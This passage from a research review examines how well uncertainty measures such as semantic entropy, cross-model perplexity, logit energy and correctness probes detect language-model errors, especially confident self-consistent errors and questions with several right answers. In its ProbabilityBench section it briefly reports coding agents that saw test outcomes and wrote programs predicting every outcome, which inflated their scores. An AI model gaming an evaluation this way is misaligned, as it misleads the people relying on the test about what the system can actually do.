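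They also reject the milder defence that consistency is a good enough stand-in for truth because consistency measures reach high AUROCs. They argue that consistency does not indicate truth when the model makes confident errors, which are the errors a user is least likely to notice.

The defenders of belief are right that no formula based only on agreement can separate a confident error from an equally consistent right answer, so it makes little sense to blame the entropy calculation for missing such errors. It is fair, though, to criticize anyone who presents the result as a general detector of false answers. Farquhar and colleagues claimed only to detect confabulations, and by that standard their measure doesn't fail when it misses a persistent misconception.

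Identical samples don't always indicate a settled belief, which weakens the defense that a measure captures what the model believes. In the example from *SPUQ*, GPT-3 confidently gave opposite answers to two wordings of the question about Jay-Z's age. Repeated sampling with either wording would have suggested a firm belief. Anyone who defends a measure this way should test that claim, for instance by checking how well the measure estimates the model's true distribution over meanings, because a high AUROC against correctness labels wouldn't show that it captures belief.

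### How often agreement is false

Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, looked separately at questions where all of a model's sampled answers had the same meaning. Their results imply the following shares of wrong answers among these unanimous cases:

| Model | Chinese factual questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 44% | 25% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | 23% | 14% |

For both models, agreement was evidence that an answer was right, but the strength of that evidence depended on the model and the questions. A unanimous answer from ERNIE on TriviaQA was right about six times in seven, while one from Qwen on the Chinese questions was right only slightly more than half the time.

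Using larger models doesn't seem to solve the problem. Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent errors and errors that varied between samples in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the errors that varied became much rarer as the models grew. Self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly, so they made up a growing share of all errors.

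Tan and colleagues then tested how well existing methods detect each kind. They built two test sets with equal numbers of wrong answers, all self-consistent in one set and none in the other. The AUROCs below are averages over four models and two datasets. Each probe is a small neural network trained on questions from the other dataset.

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
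| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Answer probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Correctness probe | 0.75 | 0.89 |

Of the three methods that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting ordinary errors and the worst at detecting self-consistent ones. Its AUROC on the self-consistent errors was below 0.5 because Tan and colleagues selected errors where the samples agreed. Those errors have entropy close to zero, while the samples for some right answers vary, so the low score doesn't mean that semantic entropy is actively misleading. If 30% of the right answers have some spread and none of the errors do, the AUROC is 0.35.

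P(True) did noticeably better than chance, which is further evidence that it is a different kind of measure from semantic entropy. A model can generate the same wrong answer fifteen times and still assign some probability that it is false when prompted to check it.

These results also suggest why semantic entropy might look worse on better models. Suppose a small model makes 40 ordinary errors and 10 self-consistent ones, and a large model makes 10 of each. With the averages in the table, semantic entropy would have an AUROC of about 0.80 on the small model and 0.67 on the large one, although it detects ordinary errors equally well on both. This may partly explain why it did so poorly on GPT-5.4 in the tests by Pawar and colleagues, where many hallucinated answers had all their samples in one cluster.

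### The lowest error rate a threshold can reach

In selective generation, a system answers only when its uncertainty is low enough. Confident errors limit how safe such a system can be, because all unanimous answers have an entropy of zero and a threshold must accept all of them or none. If a quarter of them are wrong, as with Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, the strictest threshold that still lets the system answer gives an error rate of 25%. Sampling more answers per question can lower this rate, but only if the extra samples include different answers to some of the questions the model had unanimously answered wrong.

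Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, studied this "confidently wrong" regime in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used TriviaQA and two medical datasets. For comparison they trained a correctness probe on the hidden states for the question alone. On TriviaQA, the results were:

| Model | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, correctness probe | Rank correlation of the two |
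|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.51 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.54 |

Qwen's entropy was near zero on many questions, including some it answered incorrectly. The probe's scores for these questions varied widely, and it often rated the wrong answers as riskier than the correct ones.

To test selective generation, Phillips and colleagues picked a target error rate between 5% and 30%, chose the threshold using one set of questions and measured the actual error rate on another. For Ministral 8B on the biomedical questions of BioASQ, the entropy measures couldn't bring the error rate down to 15% while still answering a useful share of the questions. When the target was strict, the actual error rate stayed well above it, a failure that the AUROC doesn't show.

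A logistic regression then combined each entropy measure with the probe. This usually improved the trade-off between errors and coverage and brought actual error rates closer to the target. The main exception was semantic entropy on the harder of the two medical datasets, where the error rate didn't reliably move closer to the target. Phillips and colleagues suggest that a probe is harder to calibrate when the model is often wrong. They say the gains need only a single pass through the model, but that can't be true of the combination with semantic entropy, which still needs the samples.

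### Scores that carry little information about truth

Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, give a more general account, which they call proxy failure. An uncertainty score is computed from the model's behaviour, so it predicts errors only where that behaviour happens to go with correctness. They prove a limit on how well it can do:

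|AUROC − ½| ≤ √( I / (2p(1 − p)) )

Here p is the share of right answers, and I is the mutual information between score and correctness, meaning how much the score reduces our uncertainty about whether an answer is right. If half the answers are right and I is 0.01 nats, out of a possible 0.69, the AUROC can't exceed 0.64. Semantic entropy is constant among unanimous answers, so for that group I is zero and the AUROC is 0.5.

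A second proof shows that there is always a possible model whose token entropy gives almost no information about whether its answers are correct. The proof uses a right and a wrong answer that differ at one key choice and are otherwise routine text, so their entropies look the same. It doesn't show how often entropy fails in this way.

The limit also holds in only one direction, since a score can be informative and still have an AUROC of 0.5. If half the wrong answers scored below every right answer and the other half scored above, two cutoffs would identify every error, but ranking the answers by score would not.

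Srey and colleagues propose a correction called Truth Anchoring, in which a small network learns from labelled answers to turn each raw score into the probability that the answer is right. For Ministral 3 8B, this lowered the calibration error on TriviaQA by 0.17 on average over ten measures, and raised the AUROC by only 0.03. A network that receives only the score can't separate two answers with the same score.

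Where the AUROC did jump, the raw score had often ranked answers in the wrong order. One measure based on hidden states went from 0.175 to 0.822 for Gemma 2 on PopQA, but reversing its ranking would have given 0.825. Calibration error is also a poor measure of what the network has learned. When half the training labels on SciQ were corrupted, it still fell by 0.22, while the AUROC dropped by 0.15.

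Their results for semantic entropy need checking before anyone uses them as evidence of proxy failure. On TriviaQA, they report an AUROC of 0.50 for Qwen3 4B, where Phillips and colleagues found 0.84 with a version of the same model. For three models on TriviaQA and SciQ, the network raised semantic entropy's AUROC by 0.12 to 0.25 without any new information. The chance of a correct answer therefore can't have simply fallen as the raw scores rose, as expected, which may mean the scores were computed incorrectly.

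The study by Agnimo and colleagues supports the claim that the link between uncertainty and error depends on the task. All six families of measures they compared were better than chance on short factual questions, but most were close to chance on responses based on supplied documents. Across models, the rankings of the measures agreed fairly well for short questions and long factual texts (Kendall's tau of 0.66 and 0.71). Tau was only about 0.3 for the document task and for a task on invented entities, which the model should decline to describe.

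The study didn't separate confident errors from other errors. In the document task, a low AUROC doesn't necessarily mean that the model was overconfident about anything false. A model that adds a correct fact from memory has good reason to be confident, but the test counts the response as a hallucination if the document doesn't support that fact.

### Comparing answers with other models

The most direct remedy is to ask another model, which may not share the mistake. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compute three numbers from sampled text:

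1. Self-disagreement is the average-dissimilarity score of Lin and colleagues, computed on the model's own answers.
2. Total uncertainty is the average dissimilarity between the model's answers and those of the comparison models.
3. Cross-model disagreement is the second number minus the first.

Suppose a model always gives 1747 as the engraver's birth year, which is wrong. One comparison model also gives 1747, and three give the correct year, 1741. If different years have a similarity of 0, self-disagreement is 0 and the other two numbers are 0.75. If all the comparison models also give 1747, all three numbers are 0 and the error goes undetected. A correct model can also trigger a false alarm, since it gets the same 0.75 when three of the four comparison models are wrong.

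Hamidieh and colleagues describe total uncertainty as the sum of the other two, but self-disagreement cancels out of that sum, leaving only the average difference between the model's answers and the comparison models' answers. Agreement between the model's own samples affects the total only indirectly, since scattered answers are less likely to match those of the comparison models.

The experiments covered five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers on ten tasks. To keep the number of samples equal, they compared two answers from each model with ten answers from one. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest self-disagreement, the wrong ones had clearly higher cross-model disagreement than the right ones. Total uncertainty had a higher average AUROC than self-disagreement on every task, with the largest gains on HotpotQA (0.15) and CoQA (0.14). On SimpleQA, using total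 uncertainty instead of self-disagreement raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The gains in selective generation were smaller. When the system declined the most uncertain fifth of the questions, accuracy on HotpotQA was 69.2% using total uncertainty, compared with 66.2% using self-disagreement. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, accuracy was lower with total uncertainty, at 73.0% compared with 75.0%. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the weak results on TruthfulQA to questions with several valid answers. Another possible reason is that models trained on similar text have picked up the same misconceptions.

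Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, use a second model without having it write anything. The second model, or verifier, reads the question and the finished answer in a single pass, and the program records the probability it gives to each token of the answer. Cross-model perplexity is

CMP = exp[ −(1/N) Σ_i ln p_v(token_i) ]

where p_v is the verifier's probability and N is the number of tokens. In their example, Llama-3-8B confidently gives 1942 as the year the US entered the Second World War, and Qwen2.5-7B finds that year improbable. An answer whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 under the verifier has a CMP of 1.4. If the last probability is 0.01 instead, the CMP is 5.2. A companion score, cross-model entropy (CME), measures how unsure the verifier is at each position, whichever token the answer contains.

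The table compares these scores with semantic entropy from ten samples and with a simple alternative where the verifier writes its own answer and the program checks whether the two answers match. Each AUROC is an average over pairs of models whose accuracy differs by more than five percentage points.

| Method | MMLU | TriviaQA with passage | TriviaQA without passage | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
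| CMP | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| CME | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |
| Match with the verifier's answer | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |

One answer from a second model beat ten more answers from the first on three of the four tests. Part of that advantage, most obviously in arithmetic, comes from the verifier being a more accurate model. If the better model is available for every question, a user might simply take its answers. But reading an answer takes much less computation than writing one, so CMP could help a service decide which questions to send to the better model.

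Cross-model scores fail when the verifier has the same gaps in its knowledge as the model it checks. On TriviaQA, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B were within one percentage point of each other in accuracy. When Qwen verified Mistral's answers, CMP had an AUROC of only 0.42, while Mistral's own token entropy reached 0.85. But on MMLU, the accuracy gap made no clear difference, and some of the best results came from models of equal size from different developers. Gorbett and Jana didn't test a verifier that was less accurate than the model it checked. CMP can also penalise a correct answer if the verifier would have phrased it differently.

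### Reading the logits

Ma and colleagues look for the missing information in the same model's logits, the raw numbers from which token probabilities are computed. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so they lose the logits' overall size. If two tokens have logits of 10 and 8, their probabilities at T = 1 are 0.88 and 0.12, and logits of 20 and 18 give the same probabilities. Ma and colleagues argue that higher logits are a sign of more thorough training on the material, so logit size could distinguish a well-founded answer from a repeated guess.

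Their measure, semantic energy, borrows from physics the idea that a low-energy state is more stable. The energy of a token is its logit with the sign reversed. For a cluster of answers C among n samples,

U(C) = −(1/n) Σ_{s in C} (average logit of the tokens in s)

A lower score means less uncertainty. If all ten answers agree and their tokens have an average logit of 20, the score is −20. If the average logit is 15, the score is −15, although semantic entropy is zero in both cases. If only six of the ten answers are in the cluster, an average logit of 20 gives −12, so agreement still affects the score.

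On unanimous answers, semantic energy had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67 across two models and two datasets, which is better than chance but too low to sort right answers from wrong ones reliably. Over all questions, its AUROC was 0.03 to 0.06 higher than semantic entropy's. Ma and colleagues compared it only with semantic entropy, which scored 0.50 on unanimous answers and can't score higher. Perplexity varies among these answers, so comparing semantic energy with perplexity would show whether the logits add anything to ordinary token probabilities.

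Ma and colleagues also acknowledge a theoretical reason for doubt. Training adjusts the probabilities, which stay the same if a constant is added to every logit, so nothing in the training objective ties the level of the logits to knowledge. Any such link must come from side effects, such as how developers initialise the network, and may therefore differ between models. Srey and colleagues tested a related energy score on single answers, and on PopQA its AUROC was 0.88 for Ministral 3, 0.55 for Qwen3 4B and 0.39 for Gemma 2. Semantic energy also needs access to logits, which few commercial services offer.

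### Probes trained on correctness

A correctness probe gets outside information from the labels it is trained on. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model's hidden states reflect the error when it answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia. They gave eleven models right and wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions and trained probes on the hidden states to distinguish the two. For the four models on which they compared methods, AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 for the probes, from 0.44 to 0.64 for P(True), and from 0.55 to 0.60 for semantic entropy.

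A simple rule worked about as well as a trained classifier. It reduces the hidden states to between two and eight dimensions, averages those of the right answers and those of the wrong answers separately, and checks which average a new answer is closer to. Moving the hidden states along the direction between the two averages also changed how often a model was wrong. Pushing those of Qwen2-7B towards "correct" as it generated answers lowered its error rate from 56% to 52%, and pushing them the other way raised it to 61%. Pushing them in random directions had almost no effect.

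These results complicate the argument about belief, because a model's hidden states may contain evidence against an answer it gives every time. But they don't show that probes catch confident errors in practice. Cho and colleagues supplied the answers, so the model might not have given the wrong ones itself. The comparison is also unfair to semantic entropy, as in the tests of semantic density, because semantic entropy gives the right and wrong answers to a question the same score. On three more ordinary datasets, P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95 for Qwen2-7B, about the same as the probe's simple rule.

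As in the earlier tests, the probes' main weakness was that they transferred poorly to other datasets. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had an average AUROC between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets, depending on the model. Training on several datasets raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the instruction-tuned models, but hardly helped the small GPT-2 models. A developer therefore needs labelled answers from varied sources, and can't be sure the probe will work on a new kind of question.

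Tan and colleagues train one probe on the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer and another on those of a second model, the verifier, that reads it. They then take a weighted average of the two scores. This raised the mean AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75 to 0.83 when the training questions came from another dataset. They chose the approach because models seldom share such errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. But a model five times as large would be expected to avoid many of these errors, so equally capable models could share more of them.

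The best weights also suggest that the verifier's size matters. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B to SciQ questions, a probe on the model's own hidden states had an AUROC of 0.825 on self-consistent errors. Adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama verifier raised this to 0.845, with equal weight on the two probes. A 70-billion-parameter Llama verifier raised it to 0.879, with 85% of the weight on the verifier's probe. With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, the best setting put all the weight on the verifier's probe.

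## Questions with several right answers

When a model is confidently wrong, its false answer gets a low uncertainty score. Questions with several right answers can cause the opposite problem, a high score for a right answer. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) compares two medical questions. "Which hormone do I lack if I have type 1 diabetes?" has one right answer, insulin, while "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?" has several.

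### Distance from the true distribution

Tomov and colleagues replace the right-or-wrong label with a probability distribution over the right answers, called p\*. If only one answer is right, p\* gives it a probability of 1. If several are right, p\* divides the probability among them. The model has its own distribution over meanings, p, which they estimate by clustering 30 sampled answers. They define the total uncertainty as the cross-entropy between the two distributions, which splits into two parts:

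−Σ_y p\*(y) ln p(y) = H(p\*) + KL(p\*‖p)

H(p\*) is the entropy of the true distribution, which is the aleatoric part. The epistemic part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p\*‖p) = Σ_y p\*(y) ln [p\*(y) / p(y)]

It is zero if the model's distribution matches the true one and grows as they move apart.

One of their questions asks for an essential component of the fire triangle. The right answers are heat, fuel and oxygen, with true probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29, so H(p\*) is 1.09. A model with exactly these probabilities has a divergence of zero. A model with probabilities of 0.8 for heat and 0.1 for each of the others has a divergence of 0.48. Semantic entropy ranks the two models in the opposite order, at 1.09 for the first and 0.64 for the second.

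### Why entropy works when one answer is right

With one right answer, H(p\*) is zero and the divergence is −ln p(right answer). High entropy then guarantees a large divergence (Theorem 3.1 in the paper), because the higher the entropy, the less probability any single answer can have, including the right one. If three answers are possible and the entropy is 0.90, as for the engraver's birth year, no answer can have a probability above about 0.64, so the divergence is at least 0.44. The guarantee gets weaker as the number of possible answers grows. With a hundred possible answers at the same entropy, the limit rises to 0.88 and the divergence could be as low as 0.12.

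Low entropy makes a small divergence likely but doesn't guarantee it, because the model may give a high probability to a wrong answer (Theorem 3.2). Suppose the entropy is low enough that the top answer must have a probability of at least 0.9. The divergence is then at most 0.11 if that answer is right and at least 2.30 if it is wrong. A model with an average divergence of 0.23 can therefore give a wrong answer this much probability on at most a tenth of all questions. If half of all questions have low entropy, the divergence must be small for at least 80% of those.

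The second guarantee depends on the model being accurate on the questions people ask it. When 44% of a model's unanimous answers are wrong, as with Qwen3-8B on the Chinese factual questions, the theorem can guarantee a small divergence for at most 56% of them.

### Why it fails when several are right

Suppose a model gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5. If the true distribution is also 50/50, the divergence is zero. If only one answer is right, the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69. The model's entropy is 0.69 in both cases, and any other number calculated from the model's probabilities alone is also unchanged.

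Proposition 3.3 extends this to any distribution p over K answers. The divergence is zero if the true distribution equals p, but at least ln K if the only right answer is the one with the lowest probability under p. More samples or a better entropy estimator can't distinguish these cases, since they only improve the estimate of p.

The proposition does not rule out methods that use information other than p. A question that begins "Name one of" plainly has several right answers, and a program could take that into account. Input clarification, for instance, looks for ambiguity in the question. Hidden states may also contain more information than p, but Tomov and colleagues have only experimental evidence about them.

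An ensemble of several models is a standard way to estimate epistemic uncertainty. The usual score is the entropy of the models' average distribution minus the average of their individual entropies, so it is high when the models disagree. When a question has one right answer, a high score implies that the average distribution diverges widely from the truth, because the score can't exceed the entropy of the average. A high score doesn't imply this when there are several right answers. For example, if the true distribution is 50/50 between A and B, and one model always answers A while another always answers B, the score is as high as it can be for two models. But their average matches the true distribution, so the divergence is zero.

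This example is slightly unfair to ensembles. The models' average has zero divergence, but each model alone always omits one of the two right answers. Their disagreement therefore does reveal a fault in the individual models, though every answer they give could still be right.

### Counting facts in Wikipedia

To test the theory, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with a known p\*. They started with the ambiguous questions of AmbigQA and the questions with several answers from *MAQA* (2024). They call the new versions AmbigQA\* and MAQA\*, and estimate p\* by counting how often Wikipedia states each answer:

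1. GPT-4.1 mini rewrites each question to ask for a single answer and picks out a keyword.
2. A search finds every passage in English Wikipedia that contains both the keyword and a candidate answer.
3. Gemma 3 12B checks whether each passage really states the fact. A passage saying that Steve Jobs was Apple's CEO, for example, doesn't say that he founded the company.
4. The program divides each answer's count by the total. It discards any question for which one of the answers has a count of zero.

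For a question about the name of a princess in *Frozen*, the search found 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. The process left 468 questions in MAQA\* and 2,553 in AmbigQA\*.

The counts seem fairly stable. Tomov and colleagues repeated them on two much larger collections of training text, RedPajama and the Pile, and got similar distributions. They also found that models came closer to p\* on questions whose answers appear more often in Wikipedia. But stable counts don't show that a model should match them, and Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach this distribution as their training data grow.

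The larger difficulty is that a model can be far from p\* without ever being wrong. Suppose a model always answers "Elsa". Its 30 samples never include "Anna", so the program assigns "Anna" a default probability of 0.01, and the divergence is 0.87. A model that guesses between two answers, only one of which is right, has a lower divergence of 0.69. Changing the default to 0.001 would raise the first model's divergence to 1.62.

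### Results by type of method

The test score is concordance, the probability that the question with the higher uncertainty score in a pair also has the larger divergence. As with AUROC, 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The table gives the range over six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, half of them instruction-tuned.

| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
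| Probability of the best answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| SAR (graded similarity) | 0.73–0.86 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Neural-network probe | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Ensemble of three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Iterative prompting was designed for questions with several right answers, but it did no better than the other measures. It puts a possible answer into the prompt and measures how much the model's own answers change, on the theory that they will change less if the model has learned the subject.

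The MAQA\* results were near-random, especially for the ensemble. On AmbigQA\*, most methods kept a weak signal, perhaps because many of its questions have one dominant answer and so resemble ordinary trivia. Scores fell as H(p\*) rose, and many methods scored below 0.5 on the most ambiguous questions. This reversal makes sense because, when several answers are about equally common, a model that always gives the same one has low entropy but a large divergence from p\*.

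Semantic entropy worked better with larger models on TriviaQA but worse on MAQA\*. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, its score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA\*. Tomov and colleagues suggest that a small model that gives varied answers usually hasn't learned any of the right ones, so the variation still indicates a lack of knowledge.

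Errors in p\* may account for part of the drop in scores from TriviaQA, where the truth is a single reference answer. When Tomov and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in the counts, semantic entropy's score for Gemma 3 12B on MAQA\* fell from 0.55 to as low as 0.50. They take this as support for their conclusion, but it also shows that the score depends on how precisely the counts determine p\*.

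### A smaller loss when the test is right or wrong

A measure that can't predict the distance from p\* may still predict wrong answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests this with 539 matched sets of three questions. In each set, one question has a single right answer, one accepts any of several, and one is too vague to answer without clarification. GPT-5 wrote or reworded the questions, and people checked and edited them. The table gives the mean PRR over five models for the first 75% of rejections. The last column mixes vague questions with single-answer ones, and a reply to a vague question counts as correct only if it asks for clarification.

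| Measure | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus vague questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Eigenvalue score | 0.580 | 0.420 | 0.427 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All sixteen measures in the study did worse on average when questions had several right answers, but they remained well above chance. Semantic density, the best measure for single-answer questions, lost more than most. It scores an answer by how well other probable answers agree with it, so each right answer lowers the others' scores. For two of the five models, however, several measures did slightly better on these questions.

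Vague questions caused the opposite problem. The models almost never asked what the user meant and tended to pick one interpretation and answer consistently, which produced low uncertainty scores. A smaller test on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 used only measures that need no token probabilities. These measures also performed worse when questions were vague or had several right answers.

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) varied the number of right answers directly in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*. Their 12,000 questions have one, two, four or six right answers and follow fixed templates, such as asking for a person who won a given award between two years. Widening the range of years adds right answers without changing the subject. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy rose from 48% on questions with one right answer to 62% on questions with six, while its average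 confidence, measured by agreement between samples, fell from 51% to 36%. Confidence fell much less for the 8-billion-parameter version, probably because it knew fewer of the right answers.

Mixing such questions with single-answer ones in a dataset also makes the measures rank answers less well. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.789 on single-answer questions and 0.725 on the full mixture. Wang and colleagues instead add up the probabilities of the sampled answers, regardless of meaning, which raised the AUROC to 0.805 and 0.767. If a model gives two headache drugs a probability of 0.45 each, the total is 0.9, whereas if it spreads its probability over hundreds of guesses, the total is small. But a model that gives two birth years 0.45 each also has a total of 0.9, and at least one of those years is wrong. The method helps because real models often guess more widely than that, but Proposition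 3.3 still applies to it.

*MAQA*, by contrast, concluded that measures based on entropy and consistency still estimate the model's uncertainty well when several answers are right. The task may explain the difference. According to Tomov and colleagues, the *MAQA* experiments asked for all the right answers at once. A model that knows the full list can give it every time, so agreement between samples is still a good sign that the model knows the answers.

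### Telling the measure that a question is ambiguous

If ambiguity misleads the measures, a program could try to detect it and adjust. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, trained one small network to predict errors on ambiguous questions and another for unambiguous ones, both using ordinary uncertainty scores. A third network estimates how likely a question is to be ambiguous and weights the other two accordingly. The table gives the PRR of semantic entropy for Qwen3-14B:

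| Dataset | No ambiguity information | The dataset's ambiguity labels | Predicted ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| TriviaQA | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |

Surprisingly, the predictions helped more than the labels used to train the predictor, even though the predictor was mediocre, with an AUROC of 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded probability is more useful than a yes-or-no label.

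It seems more likely that the predictor's output also contains information about errors, since it uses other features of the samples. The clearest sign is in iterative prompting, whose PRR on TriviaQA rose from 0.204 to 0.568 with predicted ambiguity but was only 0.196 with the labels. Knowing which questions are ambiguous therefore seems to help semantic entropy a little, and much of the remaining gain probably comes from something else.

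### Exact probabilities in simulated worlds

Wikipedia counts only estimate p\*. In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid estimating it by simulating the situations their questions describe, much as Dixon did. They built three artificial worlds, about peer review, loan defaults and an AI worker that may be leaking a secret. Each world has hidden facts with known probabilities and a fixed rule that determines the outcome from those facts. The model reads a memo that reveals some of the facts and estimates the chance of an outcome. The true chance is the total probability of the combinations of facts that fit the memo and lead to that outcome, divided by the total probability of all the combinations that fit the memo.

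In the leak world, the secret is one of 26 letters. Half the time, the worker writes it at a fixed position in an otherwise random file name. Suppose the memo narrows the secret to eight letters, and the letter at that position is one of them. That letter would appear there with probability 1/8 if the worker leaked the secret, and 1/26 if the whole name were random. The probability of a leak is therefore (1/8) / (1/8 + 1/26), or 0.765.

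Dai and colleagues gave 16 models 25 example memos with their outcomes and measured how far each model's stated probability diverged from the true one. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest in the peer-review world, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest in the other two worlds. More examples didn't always help. In the peer-review world, the average divergence of the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 0.199 with no examples to 0.411 with 50. Based on the published entropies, ignoring the memos and always stating the overall acceptance rate of 24% would give a divergence of about 0.36, which is better than Luna did with 50 examples.

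Exact probabilities also reveal misleading test scores. Dai and colleagues let some coding agents see the test outcomes, and the programs these agents wrote could predict every outcome correctly. No forecaster working only from the memos could expect to do that, because the memos don't determine the outcomes. When scored against the true probabilities, the same predictions fell below the best achievable accuracy.

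*ProbabilityBench* doesn't test semantic entropy or any other measure based on sampled answers. Its questions have two possible outcomes, and the models state a probability directly. A similar simulation with many possible answers could test those measures, but the results might not carry over to questions about the real world.

### When the system can ask a question back

All these tests assume a fixed distinction between uncertainty that comes from the question and uncertainty that comes from the model. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci argue in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) that researchers disagree on where to draw this distinction, and that it shifts during a conversation.

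They illustrate the disagreement with a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two: an event either always happens or never does. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between plausible models would call the learner's uncertainty maximal, since the two models make opposite predictions. Those who define it by the number of plausible models would call it close to minimal, since only two remain.

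In a conversation, the same uncertainty can change category. For example, a user might ask when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country. The spread of release dates is aleatoric (irreducible) if the system has to answer immediately, but epistemic (reducible) if it can ask "In which country?" It becomes aleatoric again once the system decides to stop asking. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the label depends on which uncertainty the designer intends to reduce. They would prefer systems that ask follow-up questions and explain which answers are possible and why, but they accept that a single number is still useful when another program has to decide whether to withhold an answer.

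The argument applies directly to AmbigQA\*. Tomov and colleagues say they study ambiguity that no clarification could remove, but by their own account only MAQA has such questions. Many AmbigQA questions have several answers because they are underspecified. One asks for the most common type of rock in the Earth's crust, which is granite under the continents and mafic rock under the oceans. A system that could ask which crust the user meant would have a different p\*. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) responds to Kirchhof and colleagues by separating three sources of uncertainty instead of two: ambiguous input, gaps in knowledge and the randomness of sampling.

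### What a test against p\* offers, and its cost

A test against p\* removes the luck from correctness labels. A model that guesses evenly between two dates has a divergence of 0.69 whichever one it happens to give. For a question with one right answer, the test takes little extra work, because the evaluator needs only the usual reference answer and the probability that the model gives it, which repeated sampling can estimate.

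The test also compares the model's answers with an external reference, which Temperature Sensitivity of Uncertainty (TSU) doesn't do. With the default probability of 0.01, a model that gives the same wrong answer in all 30 samples has a divergence of 4.6, while one that always gives the only right answer has a divergence of zero. TSU would be the same for both models if their scores changed with temperature in the same way.

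Evaluation takes much more work when several answers are right, because the evaluator needs a complete list of them and a defensible probability for each. The evaluator can get these by counting passages for well-documented facts, but not for a company's customer questions or a request for a short story.

Many users don't need the probabilities. Someone who asks for one princess in *Frozen* only needs the model to name a right one, so what matters is the total probability the model gives to right answers. By that standard, the model that always says "Elsa" is perfect, and an evaluator can check it with a list of right answers, without counts. The full distribution matters more when the choice among right answers has consequences. A model that recommends the same diabetes drug to everyone might always name an accepted treatment, but comparing its answers with p\* would show that it leaves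 out the alternatives. Even then, Wikipedia counts would be a poor guide, because they reflect how often people write about a drug rather than how often it is the best choice.
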